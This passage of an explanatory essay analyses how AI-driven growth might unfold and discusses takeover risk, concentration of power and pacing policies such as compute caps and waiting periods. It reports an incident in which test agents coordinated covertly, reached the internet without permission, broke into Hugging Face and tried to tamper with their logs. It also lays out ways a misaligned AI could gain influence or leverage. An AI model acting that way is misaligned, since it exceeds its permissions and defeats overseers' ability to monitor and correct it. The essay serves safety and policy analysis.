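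Furman's newer estimate is much smaller. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, published in November 2026, he estimates that building data centres has so far raised US GDP by about 0.3 percent, or about 0.6 percent including the effect of the boom in share prices. Most of the money goes to imports, which don't count as American production. If a company spends $100 million on a data centre and $70 million goes to foreign chips and equipment, the project adds only $30 million to US GDP. The 92 percent figure counted the whole investment, including imported equipment.

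Neither figure measures what AI contributes once it is running. Building data centres would add to GDP even if their chips never did anything useful. Useful work by AI should appear as higher productivity, but Furman calls the signs of that "debatable and not large". CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* argues that the recent rise in US labour productivity growth, to about 2.5 percent a year, disappears after adjusting for the business cycle. Companies produce more per worker when they use their staff and machines more fully, even if their technology hasn't improved.

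These numbers are consistent with both weak links and slow adoption, and they are strong evidence against GATE's default forecast. They can't yet be used to test the industrial explosion, because robots that can build more robots and factories don't exist. Economists can also still disagree about the next few years. Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* includes one scenario in which AI adds less than half a percentage point to yearly growth and another in which GDP is 32 percent higher by 2030.

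## What the shape means for safety and for who holds power

If progress slows after a capability jump, AI still keeps the capabilities it has gained. Even with returns to research of 0.7, the company in the hand calculation gained almost two years of progress in its first year. If its AI matched the best researchers at the start of that year, the AI would probably be well above them by the end.

The AI would also run as a great many copies. If AI could do expert research at about the running cost of today's systems, one leading company's chips could do the work of at least millions of top researchers, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Such companies now employ thousands. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark.

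### Whether one jump could be enough

The main fear is a takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend. Ord stresses that growth can be dangerous without being explosive. If AI research simply ran ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress and many of the dangers.

Faster progress would make each new model a bigger step. If a company releases a model every three months, each one currently adds three months of progress. At ten times the pace, each would add what now takes two and a half years. People would have little chance to learn from moderate harm done by moderately powerful AI. A misaligned AI that did much of the research could also corrupt every model that came after it.

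People would not speed up with the technology. Forethought imagines the developments of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years. On that timeline, the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that even a 24-hour deadline would have led to a much riskier decision.

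Developers can also lose control of AI that is nowhere near superintelligent. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI tested the hacking skills of about 1,200 agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. The incident is good evidence that oversight can fail at today's level of ability, but much weaker evidence about takeover, because that would require AI to keep control after people noticed.

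### What could hold a takeover back

Gaining power takes more than intelligence. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, explores the obstacles in a short story, *potential bottlenecks to taking over the world*. An AI called Pinky tells its owner, Brian, that taking over the world would take at least 15 years, for these reasons:

- Pinky could replace call centres, advertising and the entire software industry within a few years and earn trillions of dollars. But it would need five years to dominate the media and another five to control most government policy.
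- Managers in large organisations would game any incentives that Pinky set. Copies of Pinky could not reliably replace them, because the copies would come to understand the world differently as they learned.
- New technology would need physical experiments. Research on fusion power might go up to 100 times as fast, mostly because funding would be quicker and better directed, but building and running the experiments would speed up less than tenfold.
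- Robots need factories, supply chains and power. For at least ten years, it would be cheaper to have people build things than to replace them.

Wentworth set the story in a world where such obstacles are severe, and he doesn't think ours is like that, so the 15 years are not a forecast. One reader objected that a good AI might earn 2 percent a day on the stock market, which would multiply its money by about 140 in a year. Another replied that buying underpriced shares pushes their price up, so the returns would shrink as the AI got richer.

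Pinky's long dependence on people is the most reassuring part of the story, because an AI that needs human workers to keep its power stations and chip factories running has a strong reason not to fight them. But doing damage takes much less industry than replacing the human economy. Chan and colleagues point out that a virus copies itself and spreads on its own, while people have to make vaccines, distribute them and give them to one person at a time. Physical bottlenecks could therefore slow the defence more than the attack. An AI that could credibly threaten such an attack might be able to get what it wants without robots.

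Slower growth also gives people time to test AI and correct it. Suppose AI makes three years' worth of progress, and developers produce a new model every three months. If the progress takes three years, they can find a fault in the third model and fix it before training the fourth. If it takes four months, as in roughly 40 percent of Davidson and Houlden's simulations, they may see only one or two models. Growth that depends on construction is also easier to watch, because nobody can build a chip factory quickly and in secret, whereas software can improve inside a data centre without outsiders noticing.

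The slowdown helps only if people still have control when it begins. A misaligned AI that was already far more capable than its developers could spend the slowdown gaining influence. We therefore think the risk of takeover depends more on the size of the first jump than on the growth rate after it. A small jump followed by years of waiting for chips would be much safer than foom, but a jump to far above human level might be nearly as dangerous as foom, however slowly AI improved afterwards.

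### Who would hold power

Even if AI stays under human control, the shape of the curve affects which humans control it. A software explosion favours whoever has the most chips and the best algorithms when it starts, because nobody has time to build more chips. Power could end up with a single company. Forethought expects that a software explosion would most likely happen in the United States, which has most of the AI computing power and most of the leading developers.

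If progress also depends on better chips, the companies that make them gain influence, and so do Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. If it depends on building many more factories, mines and power stations, countries that can expand their industry quickly, such as China and the Gulf states, would probably play a large part.

Fast progress makes a small lead much more valuable. Suppose one company is three months ahead of another. At the recent pace of tenfold growth a year, the leader has 1.8 times as much effective compute. At ten times that pace, it has about 300 times as much. If both then hit the same ceiling, the second company catches up three months after the leader reaches it.

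If growth flattens soon after a jump, the leader's advantage may not last. The leader couldn't build many factories in three months, but it might be able to break into its rival's computers. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, especially in cyberspace, and that rivals who expected this might attack first.

Growth through industry would spread power among more countries, but not necessarily among more people. Forethought notes that authoritarian governments might have an advantage because they can push construction through. Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate. Chan and colleagues worry that automating the state's work would reduce that need, and this could happen even if AI improved slowly.

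Forethought advises spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and making sure many different groups have access to the best AI. This would make AI harder to keep safe, since more governments and companies would have to agree before anyone could slow it down.

### Measures for different shapes

Restrictions on new chips would do little to stop a software explosion, because it runs on chips that companies already have. Governments would have to limit how companies use those chips. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies report what they use their computing for, that independent auditors check the reports, and that at most 15 percent of the computing goes to research on making AI more capable. The rest could serve customers or go to safety research. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would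 delay the intelligence explosion by a year.

In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), quadrupling research computing only doubles the pace of progress, so a cap on research computing slows progress less than proportionally. Larsen and Dean's example company puts 64 percent of its computing into capabilities research, and cutting that to 15 percent would reduce its pace by slightly more than half. Total computing in the model doubles every six months, so after about 13 months the company would have as much computing for research as it had before the cap. The cap would have more effect if research depends heavily on large experiments, and less if AI gets good at learning from small ones.

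Tadepalli would have regulators target efficiency first, because his model suggests that a lack of efficiency gains is more likely to hold back an explosion than a lack of capability. But better algorithms would be much harder to detect than data centres.

Another approach is to slow the feedback loop in which AI improves AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls for a law that would make a company wait 60 to 90 days after training a significantly better model before using it to develop the next ones. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, quote him calling this "a control rod" for the automation loop (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). In Ord's terms, the wait sets a minimum generation time, which rules out growth to infinity.

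A waiting period barely slows research when progress is slow. If the newest model makes research 5 percent faster than the one from 60 days ago, having to use the older one slows research by about 5 percent. If the newest model makes research twice as fast, the wait halves the pace. The rule suits a software explosion because it has the most effect when the feedback loop is strongest. It would do much less to slow growth that already has to wait years for factories.

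Ord suggests requiring companies to report their generation times, particularly for initial training and reinforcement learning. A fall from six months to three and then to one would be a warning that test scores might not give. Chan and colleagues would add the share of research that AI does, how companies divide their spending between staff and computing, and any incidents involving the AI they use internally. Without such reports, a government would not know when to apply stricter rules, though the reports themselves would not slow development.

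To prevent a sudden jump in capability, Pachocki has proposed that developers agree not to go below a certain perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, until they can better understand and monitor AI. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think this would help, but less than other measures. One weakness is that companies could game the limit. For example, a model that never used the letter Z would be worse at predicting ordinary text but could still be extremely capable.

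If growth depends on factories and power stations, governments can use permits, inspections and treaties, and they have years to negotiate them. Rules for a software explosion have to be ready before it starts. Chan and colleagues say nearly everything they propose must be prepared in advance, because progress would be too fast for normal policymaking.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

In a real example from November 2026, Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the announcement, which cites no incident as the cause. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months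 apart.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, estimated how long this would delay dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026) gives a median of only 2 to 3 days in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

The estimate is so low because the company delayed only one training run, and its staff and existing models can keep running experiments and improving methods. When training starts in January, the company can use whatever they have found, so the new model should be better than one trained in November. The main loss is six weeks of the new model's help. If that help would have made research 6 percent faster, the 42-day delay sets research back by about two and a half days.

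The delay can therefore affect Anthropic's business a lot while barely postponing dangerous AI, since a product may come out six weeks late while research falls only days behind. But the estimate doesn't measure the benefit of better security and alignment, which was the purpose of the delay. One commenter wondered whether the delay was a real sacrifice, since the company might have just finished training other models and wanted the chips for the next stage of work on them. Another thought a whistleblower would probably expose a fake pause.

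Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, not to use each new frontier model for capabilities research during the first 14 days after training it. This should delay AI more than the six-week postponement if the company keeps it up, because it applies to every such model. These are the median delays that Lifland estimates for waits of different lengths, with Gould and Bostock's figures for superintelligence in the last column:

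| Wait after each new model | AI that can do all AI research | AI that can do nearly all office work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The two sets of estimates agree fairly well, but both come from the AI Futures Project's model, so neither confirms the other. The delays are short because research continues during each wait, using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he supposes that the critical stretch might take six more generations of Claude. Even if all research stopped during each wait, the six waits would add only 84 days.

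The delay needed depends on how long it takes to make very capable AI safe. Amodei has written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and Gould and Bostock reply that his proposals would not gain that much time. Lifland thinks safety requires many years of slower progress. Since the American lead over China is much shorter, he wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international agreement. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

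Many employees of leading AI companies want governments to be able to slow automated AI development. In July 2026, 1,386 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support international work on tools for doing so. There may be little time to build these tools. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that, without a deliberate slowdown, AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027.
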